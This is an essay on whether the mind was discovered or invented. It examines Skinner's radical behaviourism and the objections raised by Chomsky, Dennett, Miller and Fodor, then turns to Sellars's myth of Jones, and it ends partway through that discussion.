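# Was the Mind Discovered or Invented? Skinner, His Critics and the Attribution of Mental States to Machines

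## What it means to say that the mind was invented

People explain what others do by what they believe, want, intend and feel. For example, Mary took an umbrella because she believed that it would rain and wanted to stay dry. We can also predict that if Mary hears that the forecast has changed, she will probably leave the umbrella at home. Philosophers call this practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by mental states *folk psychology*. Few of them doubt that it works in everyday cases like this one, but they disagree about what words like "believe" and "want" name.

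A common reply is that "believes" and "wants" name two states inside Mary, which together made her reach for the umbrella. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–90) rejected this. He held that the Greeks invented the mind to explain how people know and act, and that the invention had misled psychology ever since. His opponents answer that people had beliefs and desires long before anyone had words for them. The dispute now has a practical side, because users say that a chatbot believes the shop is open or wants to help, and whether such a sentence can be literally true depends on what the verbs name.

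### The terms of the dispute

The umbrella explanation follows a general pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the pattern is roughly that someone who desires X and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y will tend to do Y, barring certain conditions. Here X is staying dry and Y is taking the umbrella. Neither the desire nor the belief is enough alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out, a person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks that it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet.

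Her belief and her desire are both *intentional states*, which means that they are about something. "Intentional" is a technical term here and does not mean "on purpose". In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the example of icebergs: a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Philosophers call an intentional state a *propositional attitude* when a "that" clause can give its content. If Mary believes that it will rain, a farmer hopes that it will, and the organiser of a village fête fears that it will, they have different attitudes to the same proposition.

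Many philosophers think that Mary can believe this only if she has a *mental representation* of the coming rain, an inner state that stands for the rain and guides her behaviour by doing so. A simple organism shows how an inner state might stand for something. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north points partly downward, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, because their function is to indicate that direction. He did not credit the bacteria with beliefs, because he thought that having beliefs required an integrated set of representational systems, some of them acquired by learning.

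The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) separates a "heavy-duty" reading of statements such as "Mary believed it would rain" from a "light-duty" one. On the heavy-duty reading, the speaker claims that Mary had an inner representation of rain that helped to cause what she did. On the light-duty reading, the speaker gives a useful description of Mary without making any claim about what is inside her. Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary speakers intend the heavy-duty reading. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that no good evidence supports this assumption, and that recent experiments fit the idea that people treat beliefs as "patterns of living" which put behaviour in context. If Curry is right, the inner causes belong to a philosopher's account of folk psychology, and refuting them would not show that ordinary statements about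 Mary's beliefs are false.

### Three questions and four examples

Someone who says that people invented the mind may be answering any of three questions. The question of origin is whether people made the concept at some time, before which nobody had it. The question of reference is whether anything fits the concept. The question of dependence is whether the practice of using the concept creates the thing it describes. Writers outside psychology also conflate these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) notes that people call concepts and theories, facts in general, and human traits "invented" or "made up", and that the implications differ in each case. The answers to the three questions can differ widely for a single concept, as four examples unrelated to the mind show.

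Chemists formed the concept of oxygen in the 1770s and got part of it wrong. Antoine Lavoisier chose a name that means "acid-former" because he thought every acid contained oxygen, but hydrochloric acid does not. The concept still named a gas that people were breathing before there were any chemists. Similarly, physicists drastically changed their account of light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but they never concluded that light did not exist.

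The concept of phlogiston also has a date and authors. Chemists before Lavoisier used the word for a substance they thought burning bodies give off. The theory explained why a candle goes out in a sealed jar (the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold), but no such substance exists, and later chemists dropped the concept. "Oxygen" survived Lavoisier's error about acids because enough of what he believed was true of a real substance, whereas too little of what chemists believed about phlogiston was true of anything. This difference is a matter of degree, and no rule determines how much error a concept can contain and still name something. Much of the later quarrel over belief is about whether that concept contains too much error to name anything.

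Money, by contrast, depends on people treating it as money. Vooys and Dick, in *Money and Mental Contents*, observe that money is obviously a human invention and just as obviously has causal powers, since having or lacking it determines what people can do. People can buy lunch with a banknote because others will accept it from the seller in turn. If everyone stopped treating it as money, only the paper would remain, whereas fires would go on burning even if everyone forgot about oxygen.

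The word "because" can mean two things here, which writers on social construction distinguish. A practice can cause a thing to exist, as watchmaking causes watches to exist, or it can be part of what the thing is. The philosopher John Searle gives the example of a cocktail party, because a gathering is a cocktail party only if people take it for one. An object with all the works of a watch, by contrast, could in principle have always existed without anyone making it. The causal claim about the mind would be that children who grow up among people who talk of beliefs come to think and act differently from children who do not. That claim is modest, and observation could support it. The claim that having a belief consists in being regarded by others as a believer is much stronger. Most people would say that beliefs, like oxygen, can exist without anyone having a concept of them. A writer in The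 New York Review of Books explicitly takes this view of psychological facts, grouping them with physical and biological facts and contrasting them with facts about money and marriage.

Money is also an awkward model for belief. Vooys and Dick argue that a five-dollar bill works as money only when someone accepts it for what it can buy; accepting it for use as a bookmark is barter. Money therefore could not exist in a world without mental contents. Anyone who proposes that beliefs, like money, are real because people treat them as real has to explain what "treating as real" is, if not a kind of believing. The philosopher Francesco Guala would dispute the claim that money depends on why people accept it, since he counts as money whatever functions as money in a group, regardless of what the group thinks about it.

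The centre of gravity is harder to classify than any of these, because people can agree on all the physics and still disagree about whether it is real. It has no mass or colour, and *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (Dennett, 1992) calls it a "theorist's fiction". If someone sticks a lump of bubble gum on the handle of a jug, the jug's centre of gravity shifts to a new place without passing through the points between, as no particle does. Yet "because its centre of gravity is so low" is a good explanation of why a lamp does not tip over, and it competes with plainly causal explanations such as "because someone nailed it to the table".

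Dennett had long compared beliefs with centres of gravity, and critics objected to the comparison from opposite sides. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) quotes Peter Smith, who held that statements about such points are strictly false but handy simplifications, and Dretske, who declared himself a realist about centres of gravity. Dennett then shows how little it takes to define an abstract object. His example is "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity but of no use to anyone. A centre of gravity deserves more respect because it helps to describe real forces. Whether that makes it real, or only useful, depends on what one means by "real". It is clearer that a centre of gravity does not depend on people, since a lamp would stay upright even if nobody had devised the calculation.

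A thing can also exist without being of interest to science. A *natural kind* is a grouping that exists in nature and supports reliable generalisation. Gold is a natural kind, for example, and all pure samples of it have the same melting point. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) describes natural kinds, very roughly, as those that feature in scientific explanations. Weeds are real plants, but what makes them weeds is largely that somebody does not want them there. Botanists have no use for the category, and it is not a natural kind. Beliefs might be like weeds, so showing that a mature science can do without the category of belief would not by itself show that nobody believes anything.

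### Which part of the mind?

"The mind" is a loose expression, so the claim that people invented it could be about any of three things. The first is the *inner-place idea of mind*, the idea that the mind is one private inner place containing all of a person's mental states. English speakers use this idea when they talk of keeping something at the back of their minds or searching their memories. The second is attitudes, such as belief and desire, which do not require an inner place. Mary, for example, still believes that she has a head when she is asleep and not thinking about it. The third is felt states, such as pain, which matter to the person who has them because of how they feel.

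Evidence about one of these can have almost no bearing on another. Suppose historians showed beyond doubt that no one before a certain century spoke of a private inner place. That would be a striking fact about the idea of an inner place, but it would give no reason to think that earlier people felt no pain from toothaches, and little reason to think that they took cover from the rain without expecting to get wet if they stayed out in it.

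Philosophers and psychologists have given mixed verdicts on the mind, and none of the four discussed here simply believes or disbelieves in it. Dennett defends a "mild realism" about beliefs, but he compares the self to a character in a novel and argues that the usual notion of private, subjective qualities of experience is too confused to correspond to anything in the mind. Paul Churchland, the best-known critic of belief, leans the other way. He expects science to discard beliefs but to identify felt qualities with states of the brain. U. T. Place, a philosopher and psychologist, analysed belief as a family of behavioural tendencies but did not extend the analysis to every kind of mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, Skinner readily admitted that inner events exist but objected to using them to explain behaviour.

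### Five positions

Five positions compete over what "believed" and "wanted" name when Mary takes her umbrella.

- **Radical behaviourism**, Skinner's view, explains what Mary does, including whatever she privately thinks and feels, by her heredity and her history with rain and umbrellas, without appeal to a mind.
- **Realism** is the view that the words name states that exist and have effects whether or not anyone ascribes them to her.
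- **Eliminativism** is the view that the words belong to a false theory and name nothing, as "phlogiston" names nothing.
- **Pattern views** come in two main forms: for dispositionalists, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and for interpretationists it is to be correctly interpretable as believing it.
- **Mental fictionalism** is the view that talk of Mary's inner states is a useful fiction and not a description of her.

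None of the five views depends on the question of origin alone. A realist and an eliminativist could agree on the year in which people first formed the concept of belief and still disagree about whether Mary has any beliefs. A position on one target also doesn't determine a position on the others, so a fictionalist about belief can be a realist about pain. The border between realism and the pattern views is also unclear, since a dispositionalist may insist that Mary's dispositions are as real as anything else about her.

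## Skinner's argument that the mind was invented to explain behaviour

When a hungry rat presses a lever and food appears, the rat presses the lever more often. Skinner said that the food *reinforces* the pressing, and he called the relations between a situation, an act and its consequences *contingencies of reinforcement*. He thought that these contingencies, together with heredity, account for most of what people do. On his view, Mary takes her umbrella because rain has followed similar skies before and umbrellas have kept her dry. Behaviourists call the rival practice of explaining acts by mental causes *mentalism*. Anyone who thinks mentalism is a mistake has to explain why nearly everybody makes it, and Skinner's story about the invention of the mind was part of his explanation.

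### How the claim changed

Skinner told this story several times between the early 1960s and his death in 1990, changing it as he went. In *Behaviorism at Fifty*, an essay reprinted in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (Skinner, 1969), he gave the mind two separate origins. The first, long before the Greeks, was the practice of explaining actions by an inner agent. A man who dreamed of a distant place, though he had plainly stayed in bed, concluded that part of him had left his body. People then used this detachable self to explain odd behaviour, as when they said that a spirit possessed someone. The second origin came from the Greeks, who could not see how a man could know an object across the room without touching it. One solution was that he was in touch with a copy of it inside his body. Skinner's evidence was Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. This evidence is weak,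 because Plato introduced the cave as an image of education and the lack of it, not as a theory of inner copies.

In *Humanism and Behaviorism* (1972), Skinner asked whether he really meant that Plato never discovered the mind, and answered "Yes, I do." He added that Aquinas, Descartes, Locke and Kant had busied themselves with by-products of behaviour. By-products exist, so on this account the philosophers had found something, but not the cause of behaviour. In *About Behaviorism* (1974), he wrote that Plato "invented one version" of the mind, which suggests there were others.

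Skinner made the argument most bluntly in *Why I Am Not a Cognitive Psychologist* (1977), where he wrote that the Greeks "invented the mind to explain how the real world could be known". In his account, they had no adequate physics of light and sound and no chemistry of taste and smell, and they thought that knowing a thing meant being intimate with it, so they placed copies of the world inside the knower. He also claimed that "cognition" is related to "coitus", but the Latin words behind them share only a prefix. He repeated the account in a 1979 lecture, published by Strapasson and Morris (2026) in *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, and called the inner copies an "elaborate fiction".

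In *Can Psychology Be a Science of Mind?* (1990), Skinner made a much milder claim than before. He suggested that the Greeks were probably "the first to talk at great length about what they saw within themselves", and that by doing so they set up the conditions under which people learn to introspect.

These are different claims. In 1977 Skinner was addressing the question of reference, and he held that nothing fits the concept of an inner copy, just as nothing fits the concept of phlogiston. In 1990 he was describing a practice, and he assumed that people had something within themselves to see. The 1977 claim is also narrower than it sounds. It targets the idea of the mind as an inner place full of pictures, and someone could accept it and still hold that Mary believes it will rain and that her tooth hurts. Skinner offered little history for any version beyond the cave and some word origins.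 Whether the Greeks or anyone before them lacked a concept of mind is a question for historians and linguists, but his other arguments do not depend on when the concept arose.

### Private events

Many readers have taken Skinner to deny that people have thoughts and feelings. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, quotes the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser, who wrote in 1967 that radical behaviourists from Watson to Skinner wanted to explain human action by observable variables alone. Skinner complained about this reading for decades. His list of common false claims about behaviourism begins with the charge that it ignores consciousness, feelings and states of mind. He had already written in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that his objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist" but that they were irrelevant to the kind of analysis he wanted.

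His critics had in mind *methodological behaviourism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the view that mental states are private and that science, which needs public evidence, cannot study them. The encyclopedia finds this theme throughout the work of John B. Watson (1878–1958), the American psychologist who founded behaviourism. Skinner was less sure that Watson had said it. In the 1979 lecture he blamed the view on the logical positivists, philosophers who admitted into science only what two people can observe, and he called it "a great mistake" to leave out what a person feels in his own body.

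Skinner based his own position on the view, set out in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* (1945), that the distinction between public and private is not the same as the distinction between physical and mental. Methodological behaviourists accept that there is a private realm but do not study it. Skinner included private events in his account but denied that they are made of anything special. His toothache, he wrote, was "just as physical as my typewriter". He also thought that scientists could discuss things nobody can measure. He pointed out that physicists assume a man who tosses a penny upwards pushes the Earth down a little, though no instrument could detect the movement.

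Private events raise a problem about language, the main subject of the 1945 paper. A parent can teach a child the word "red" because both of them can see the red ball, but it is harder to explain how anyone teaches "toothache" when only the child can feel the tooth. Skinner thought that the people around the child, whom he called the *verbal community*, must rely on public signs. *Psychology as a Science of Subject and Comportment* counts at least four methods in his account. Adults may see the cause, as when something hits the child, and say that it hurts. They may see other effects of the same cause, such as a hand on the jaw, a grimace or a groan. The child may learn to describe something he does openly, such as counting aloud, and keep using the description when he does it too quietly for anyone to notice. He may also extend a word from a public thing to a private one that is partly like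 it, as when a child who knows what sharp pins do calls a stomach pain sharp.

None of these methods is dependable. The child may be holding his jaw for some other reason, and the adults have no way to check. Skinner concluded that this is why words for private events have never settled into a stable vocabulary. A community can train a child to distinguish red from orange precisely, but not nearly as well to distinguish diffidence from embarrassment. This led Skinner to reverse a long tradition in philosophy. Descartes thought he knew his own mind better than he knew the outside world. Skinner replied that Descartes had to begin as a baby, and that other people had to teach him to notice and report that he was thinking. A gymnast can turn a perfect handspring without being able to say what her body is doing. She becomes aware of it, in Skinner's sense, when people ask her and she learns to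 answer.

The account presupposes that the child feels something before he has a word for it. Skinner said outright that responses to private stimuli are common and that the problem is to explain them. So the 1945 paper does not support the idea that people invented pain. The verbal community supplies the word and, with it, a certain kind of self-knowledge. This is close to the causal claim about mental talk, that growing up among people who talk about feelings changes what a child can notice and report.

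In *The Problem of Consciousness* (1967), a debate with Skinner, the American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued that if conscious events are distinct from bodily ones, studying only the body cannot be an adequate way to study the mind. He also thought it self-evident that the experience of pain is not a physical movement, since no movement is dull or excruciating. Skinner answered that such adjectives first described the causes of pain. Dull objects cause dull pains, sharp objects cause sharp ones, and "excruciating" comes from crucifixion. This explains the adjectives well but does not meet the objection, because someone can know all about the word "excruciating" and still wonder how a process in the nerves could feel like that. Skinner was right that being inside the skin does not make an event non-physical, but Blanshard's objection was based on how pain feels rather than where it occurs.

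### Explanatory fictions

Skinner thought that much of psychology was no better than the medical candidate's answer in Molière's last play. When doctors ask the candidate why opium puts people to sleep, he replies that it contains a sleep-inducing virtue, and they applaud. Skinner described a report on a scientific conference that began with the fact that fewer than ten per cent of scientists produce more than ninety per cent of scientific innovations. The explanation, as he paraphrased it, was that only a few scientists possess creativity. But the only evidence of their creativity was that they had produced the innovations.

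An *explanatory fiction* is an inner cause that someone infers from behaviour and then uses to explain the same behaviour. Skinner's plainest case is the instinct for building nests. If the phrase means only that certain birds tend to build nests, it cannot explain why they do. As a rough test, he thought we should be suspicious when a mental process so easily turns out to have just the properties needed to account for what happened. He allowed that there was "nothing wrong with an inner explanation as such", but objected that nobody could contradict a careless one.

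After watching Skinner train a pigeon to turn in circles for food, his students wrote that the bird hoped, expected or felt that food would come, although they had seen only that it turned more often and more skilfully. Skinner suggested that they were describing what they would have felt in the pigeon's place.

Molière's candidate deserves a little more credit than he usually gets. His answer at least identifies opium as the cause of the sleep, so chemists can study the opium to find out how it works. Early in the nineteenth century they isolated morphine from it, and the "virtue" turned out to have a chemical basis. An explanation with a fault like this one may therefore only be unfinished.

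Beliefs also differ from nest-building instincts because a belief predicts many kinds of act, while the instinct predicts only more nests. If a neighbour sees the umbrella and infers that Mary believes it will rain, he can predict that she will bring in the washing, put off painting the fence and say "yes" if someone asks her whether rain is coming. If she does none of these things, he has reason to think he was wrong. Skinner's charge therefore holds against explanations like "he did it because he felt like it", where the act is the only evidence of the feeling, but it is much weaker against belief and desire, which connect many different acts. Perhaps Mary's history would predict the same acts without the belief, as a behaviourist might say, but that is a claim that her belief is unnecessary, and it needs a separate argument.

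### Inner copies and the little man

An American educational film of the period, *Gateways to the Mind*, showed a man pricking his finger. Flashes of lightning run up his nerves to a television screen in his brain, where a little man wakes up, sees the screen and pulls a lever. More lightning then runs down to the muscles, and the finger jerks away. Skinner remarked that explaining the little man's behaviour, which the film did not do, would presumably have required another film, and then another.

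Skinner thought that every theory of inner copies leaves unexplained how a person sees or uses the copy. Suppose someone coated the visual area of the brain with photographic emulsion and developed a clear picture of whatever its owner was looking at. Many people would call this a triumph, but Skinner called it a disaster, because physiologists would then have to explain how the person sees the picture, with less of the brain left to do the seeing. A psychologist might also say that a resident of a town carries a *cognitive map* of it in her head. Skinner made the same objection, asking whether she would need a map of the map if she had to learn to follow the first one.

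Skinner's alternative was to treat seeing as something that people do. People learn to see wolves when wolves are there, and can later do some of the same seeing when they are not. Skinner held that a dream about a wolf involves no picture of a wolf, just as it involves no actual wolf. In the 1979 lecture he illustrated this with a story about the painter Whistler, who put a model in the basement and his students' canvases upstairs, and then moved the canvases up a floor at a time. By the fifth floor the students had learned to look very carefully. Skinner said that they had become able to see the model from the fifth floor, whereas most people would say that they had carried an image up the stairs. On his account, there was no image until they painted one. He thought memory works the same way, in that experience changes a person without leaving a record for the person to look up.

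Any theory on which someone inside has to look at the copy does face the regress. But an inner state can stand for something without anyone looking at it. A marine bacterium's magnets, for example, turn it downward without anything inside it inspecting them. A computer is a more elaborate case. In the comparison that many cognitive psychologists favour, as Moore describes it, software moves representations between memory locations according to rules, with no viewer inside the machine.

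Dennett made the general point in "Skinner Skinned", an essay in his book *Brainstorms* (1978). He agreed with Skinner that nobody can explain intelligence by citing an inner agent who is just as intelligent, but denied that mental terms always do this. Psychologists may use them provisionally, as long as they can eventually describe a mechanism that does the same job. Elsewhere in the book he explained how they might divide the inner agent into a team of less intelligent ones, and keep dividing those until each has a job so simple that a machine could do it. The explanation then no longer relies on an intelligent inner agent, so the regress ends.

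In *The Origins of Cognitive Thought*, Skinner (1989) considered the suggestion that the brain stores a digital code rather than a picture. He objected that when we recall a scene we see something much like the original, so the stored copy would have to be a picture. But a digital photograph also looks like its subject on a screen, even though the memory card stores it as code. The objection is also surprising coming from Skinner, because it relies on introspection to reveal how the brain stores things, and in the same essay he insisted that people have no sensory nerves going to the parts of the brain where the important events presumably occur.

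### Acts with no visible trigger

When a puff of air makes an eye blink, anyone can see the cause. Most human acts are instead what Skinner called *operant*, meaning that their likelihood depends on the consequences that similar behaviour has had before. An operant act has no trigger that an onlooker can point to. The situation makes it more likely without compelling it, and the consequences that strengthened it may lie years in the past. Because the act seems to come from nowhere, people supply a cause and put it inside the person. Skinner thought that intention, purpose and will were invented in this way.

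Skinner compared inventing a mind to explain behaviour with crediting an animal's design to a designer. Natural selection, like the shaping of behaviour, works through past consequences that nobody can see by looking at the finished animal, and people who did not know about it assumed a designer. People also talk about the wind as though it had preferences when they say it "bloweth where it listeth". Skinner still thought talk of intention could be meaningful. He said he went to a drinking fountain "with the intention" of getting a drink in the sense that he had got a drink there before.

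But people do many sensible things for the first time. Skinner answered that someone who has never visited the fountain may be following directions, and that a history of reinforcement has taught him to do so. He called this *rule-governed* behaviour. It accounts for a good deal, including how a driver can reach a city she has never visited without wandering until she finds it.

Dennett tested the answer with the example of a robbery. A man who has never been robbed before hands over his wallet when a mugger demands his money or his life. The everyday explanation is that he believes the threat and wants to live. Skinner has to say that the man's past has reinforced acts of some kind that includes this one, perhaps doing what dangerous people tell him to do. That may be true, but nobody has observed the relevant history. Skinner infers it from the act it is supposed to explain, just as his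 opponents infer a belief. It is also hard to say which past occasions count as similar without mentioning what the man took the mugger's words to mean.

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) had already raised a broader version of this objection in his review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* (1957). He described the book's goal as predicting and controlling what people say by observing and manipulating their physical environment, using only notions such as stimulus and reinforcement. Chomsky argued that these notions had a reasonably clear meaning in animal experiments but lost it outside the laboratory. An experimenter can count a rat's lever presses before and after giving it food, but Skinner also spoke of reinforcement when a man talks to himself because he likes to, and when a writer works for readers who will be born after his death. If a reinforcer need never reach the person whose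 behaviour it strengthens, "X is reinforced by Y" means little more than that X wants or likes Y.

The review was equally critical of Skinner's term "stimulus". If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributes the remark to subtle properties of the painting. But the same person might have said that it was hanging too low or that it clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner could match each remark to a property of the scene, but only after hearing it. He had found the same fault in mental causes, which always turn out to have just the properties that the explanation needs.

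Behaviourists have a good answer for laboratory behaviour. The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out in 1950 that once experimenters find that food strengthens lever-pressing, they can predict that it will strengthen other acts too, such as pulling a chain. "Reinforcer" is then no emptier than "belief" is when Mary's neighbour uses it to predict what she will do about the washing. Skinner claimed less about everyday speech. He said that he was interpreting familiar facts using laboratory principles, as geophysicists interpret the Earth's core using laws tested on materials under pressure. This is reasonable if the terms keep their meaning, as "pressure" does when applied to both the core and a laboratory press. But Chomsky objected that reinforcement in a conversation differs from reinforcement in a rat's box, and the comparison with geophysics does not answer that objection.

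### Skipping the inner link

Suppose that harsh punishment in childhood leaves an adult anxious, and that the anxiety makes him avoid strangers. Skinner called the anxiety a "mental way station" between the punishment and the avoidance. A psychologist who explains the avoidance only by the anxiety has given an incomplete explanation, since the anxiety also needs explaining. If she then explains the anxiety by the punishment, she could have connected the punishment with the avoidance directly.

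Let E be the environment and its history, I the inner state and B the behaviour. If E fixes I, so that I = f(E), and I fixes B, so that B = g(I), then B = g(f(E)). Anyone who knows this combined relation can predict B from E without mentioning I. Skinner thought that relating behaviour directly to the environment was also more useful. He wrote that it doesn't help to be told we can get an animal to drink by making it thirsty unless we are also told how to make it thirsty. When a British statesman blamed street crime on young people's frustration, Skinner replied that the remedy was still to change the schools and the economy.

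The argument that science can skip inner links does not apply to the same cases as the charge that they are fictional. A link must exist to be skipped, so being able to skip it is no reason to call it an invention. In practice, Skinner thought the nest-building instinct was fictional. He accepted that thirst was real but thought science could do without it.

In "The Theoretician's Dilemma" (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel set out a general form of reasoning like Skinner's, which he did not accept. Scientists use theoretical terms to get from some observations to others. If the terms succeed, there must be laws that connect the observations directly, so the terms are unnecessary. If they fail, they are unnecessary anyway. This argument would remove electrons and genes from science along with beliefs. Hempel thought that theoretical terms, besides serving as steps in a deduction, also support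 inferences that are only probable. For example, something that smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine is probably white phosphorus, so it will probably catch fire at about 30°C. Without the idea of phosphorus, no strict law about smells and solubility gives any reason to expect a fire.

In 1959 the American psychologist Neal Miller replied with an example from rat experiments. An experimenter can make a rat drink by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. She can measure the result by how much it drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine she has to add before it stops drinking. Linking each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects takes nine relations. If every cause acts on a single inner variable, thirst, and thirst acts on every effect, six are enough. With ten causes and ten effects, direct links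 take 100 relations and links through thirst take 20. With two of each, both take four, which may be why skipping the inner link looks attractive in simple examples.

Another reason to posit thirst is that the hypothesis can be refuted. If there is only one such variable, two treatments that make rats drink equal amounts should also make them press the lever equally fast and tolerate equally bitter water. If they do not, the experimenter needs more than one variable. However, economy alone does not show that thirst is a state inside the rat. A centre of gravity also simplifies many calculations, and a behaviourist could accept Miller's variable as a convenient summary of how the measurements are related.

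The philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a vending machine, which Moore recounts, is a stronger challenge to the behaviourist. Suppose a drink costs two coins. Someone puts in one coin and walks away, and the next customer puts in one coin and gets a drink. Fodor explains this by the machine's internal state after it registered the first coin. A follower of Skinner can reply that the machine's history explains it equally well, because that history includes the first coin.

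Both are right about this machine. But suppose a technician resets the counter in one of two machines that have taken the same coins. The machines will now behave differently despite having the same coin history. Something similar can happen to people when a stroke destroys a memory. It is much more common for different histories to lead to the same behaviour. Mary may expect rain because of the sky, the radio or a neighbour's remark, and in each case she takes the umbrella and brings in the washing. All three histories leave her expecting rain. Anyone who insists on explaining her acts directly by her history has to connect each history with each act, which is Miller's problem again.

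Skinner always accepted that behaviour depends on processes inside the organism. In *The Origins of Cognitive Thought* he acknowledged two gaps in any behavioural account, one between a stimulus and the response and the other between a consequence and the change it produces, and said that only brain science could fill them. He objected to psychologists filling them by guesswork, and in 1987, in a passage that Moore quotes, he called cognitive science "premature neurology". Some later behaviourists, including John Staddon, have put inner states back into their theories. The remaining disagreement is about whether the states that psychologists infer from behaviour correspond to anything that brain scientists will find, a question on which experiments can provide evidence.

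### What the words used to mean

Late in life Skinner turned to the dictionary for evidence. In his 1989 essay he went through about eighty English words for states of mind and mental processes, and argued that almost all of them began as words for acts or for the settings in which people act. He admitted that the earliest meanings of many words are lost and claimed only "a plausible general case". These are some of his examples:

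| Word | Earlier meaning, according to Skinner |
|---|---|
| agony | struggling or wrestling |
| attitude | the position of the body before an act |
| intention | stretching |
| worry | choking, as a dog does to a rat |
| comprehend | to seize or grasp |
| compare | to put things side by side |
| ponder | to weigh |
| decide | to cut off |
| calculation | the use of pebbles to keep count |

Skinner took the pattern to show that each supposed mental process is a copy of something people do in the open. We put two pieces of cloth side by side to see whether they match, and then imagine an inner person who does the same with two ideas.

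An obvious objection is that a word's origin does not determine what it names now. "Oxygen" names a real gas, although Lavoisier coined the word in the mistaken belief that all acids contain it. "Muscle" comes from the Latin for "little mouse". Skinner himself used "stimulus", the Latin for a goad, for such things as a red light shown to a pigeon.

Skinner himself raised the objection that a jury does not weigh evidence the way a grocer weighs potatoes. He answered that a metaphor carries a word from one thing to another because the two share a property. To weigh something is to convert one kind of thing into another. The scales turn potatoes into a number, and the jury turns evidence into a verdict. People who have seen the first can more easily recognise the second. He expected his opponent to insist that potatoes are weighed in the physical world and evidence in the mind, and replied that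 nobody can say clearly what this mind is or does.

The answer explains how "weigh" could come to be used for evidence in a courtroom as well as potatoes at a market. Giving this answer also means conceding that the word now correctly describes something jurors do, mostly in silence. What happens in a juror during that silence is still an open question. It might be very quiet behaviour, as Skinner thought, or a process over mental representations, as his opponents think, and the word's origin does not support one view over the other.

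Skinner's 1945 work makes the difficulty worse for him. If people have inner states that no one else can feel, they still needed names for them that others could teach, and others could teach only words for things everyone could see. English would therefore have many words like "ponder" and "comprehend" whether its speakers had been naming real inner states or making them up.

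## The realist case: an invented concept can name something real

Skinner argued that people can teach each other words only through things that everyone can see. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) largely agreed, but he thought that people who began with words for public things could later form concepts of inner states, and that these concepts could be correct. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he illustrated this with a piece of "anthropological science fiction", in which a man named Jones invents the concept of a thought, and the concept fits something his people had been doing all along. According to Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, no other philosophical science fiction of its half-century had as much influence on the philosophy of mind.

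### Jones's theory

Jones's people speak what Sellars calls a Rylean language, after the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had analysed much of our talk about the mind as talk about what people do and would do. They can describe stones, weather and each other's behaviour. They can also say what would happen under certain conditions, for example that a man would eat if someone gave him food. But they have no words for thoughts or sensations.

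Sellars then gives them two more abilities. They learn to talk about whether remarks are true and what they mean, so they can say that "Es regnet" means that it is raining. They also learn to explain things they can see by things they cannot see. They might say that one of two similar berries makes people ill because of something hidden in it.

Jones now notices that people behave just as intelligently when they are silent as when they talk themselves through a task. A hungry woman may say "Here is something to eat" and then eat it, or she may eat it without a word. Jones proposes that the cause both times is an inner episode, rather like saying the sentence, which he calls a thought. When she does speak, her speech is the last stage of a process that began with the thought.

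Speech is Jones's model for thoughts, much as colliding billiard balls are a model for the molecules of a gas. Sellars points out that a model needs a commentary to limit the comparison. Molecules are not shiny, and Jones's thoughts involve no hidden tongue and make no sound. The important similarity is that thoughts, like speech, mean something. Jones's people already know what it is for a remark to be about rain, so they can understand what it would be for a thought to be about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls this account of thinking "proto-functionalist". Functionalists hold that something is a belief or a thought because of what causes it and what it causes.

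At first Jones's people use the theory only to interpret behaviour. Tom watches Dick and concludes that Dick is thinking that it will rain, and Dick can reach the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence. Then Jones trains them. When Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour supports this and frowns if it does not. Eventually Dick can say fairly reliably what he is thinking without observing his own behaviour.

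This closely resembles Skinner's account of how a child learns the word "toothache", and Sellars credits Skinner with stressing that people learn language in public. Skinner emphasised how unreliable such training must be, whereas Sellars concluded that a concept can have a public origin and still apply to something that one person can report in a way that others cannot. This privacy is limited, because Dick's behaviour remains evidence of what he thinks, just as the pressure of a gas is evidence about its molecules.

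Jones later produces a second theory, about sensations. When someone sees a red triangle, he says, an "impression" occurs in her, and his model for it is a red, triangular replica. He again qualifies the model with a commentary. The impression is not itself red or triangular, but impressions resemble and differ from each other in a way that corresponds to how colours and shapes do. The replica merely occurs in the perceiver, and nobody inside her looks at it, so the theory does not need the little man whom Skinner mocked.

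### Why a posited thing can be real

A made-up story cannot show how people actually got the concept of a thought. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates the story as a conditional claim that people with certain abilities would acquire the concept if they learned Jones's theory and received his training. This claim needs no historical support, but such people must be possible. Triplett and deVries discuss whether they are in a dialogue, *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?* One reason to doubt it is that Jones's people discuss the meaning of each other's remarks before they have any idea that speakers think. We normally distinguish a person who means that it is raining from a parrot that makes the same sounds by supposing that the person has something in mind. Sellars would answer that the difference lies in how the words are used. "Es regnet" has causes and effects among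 Germans that parallel those of "It is raining" among English speakers, but a parrot's utterances lack these causes and effects.

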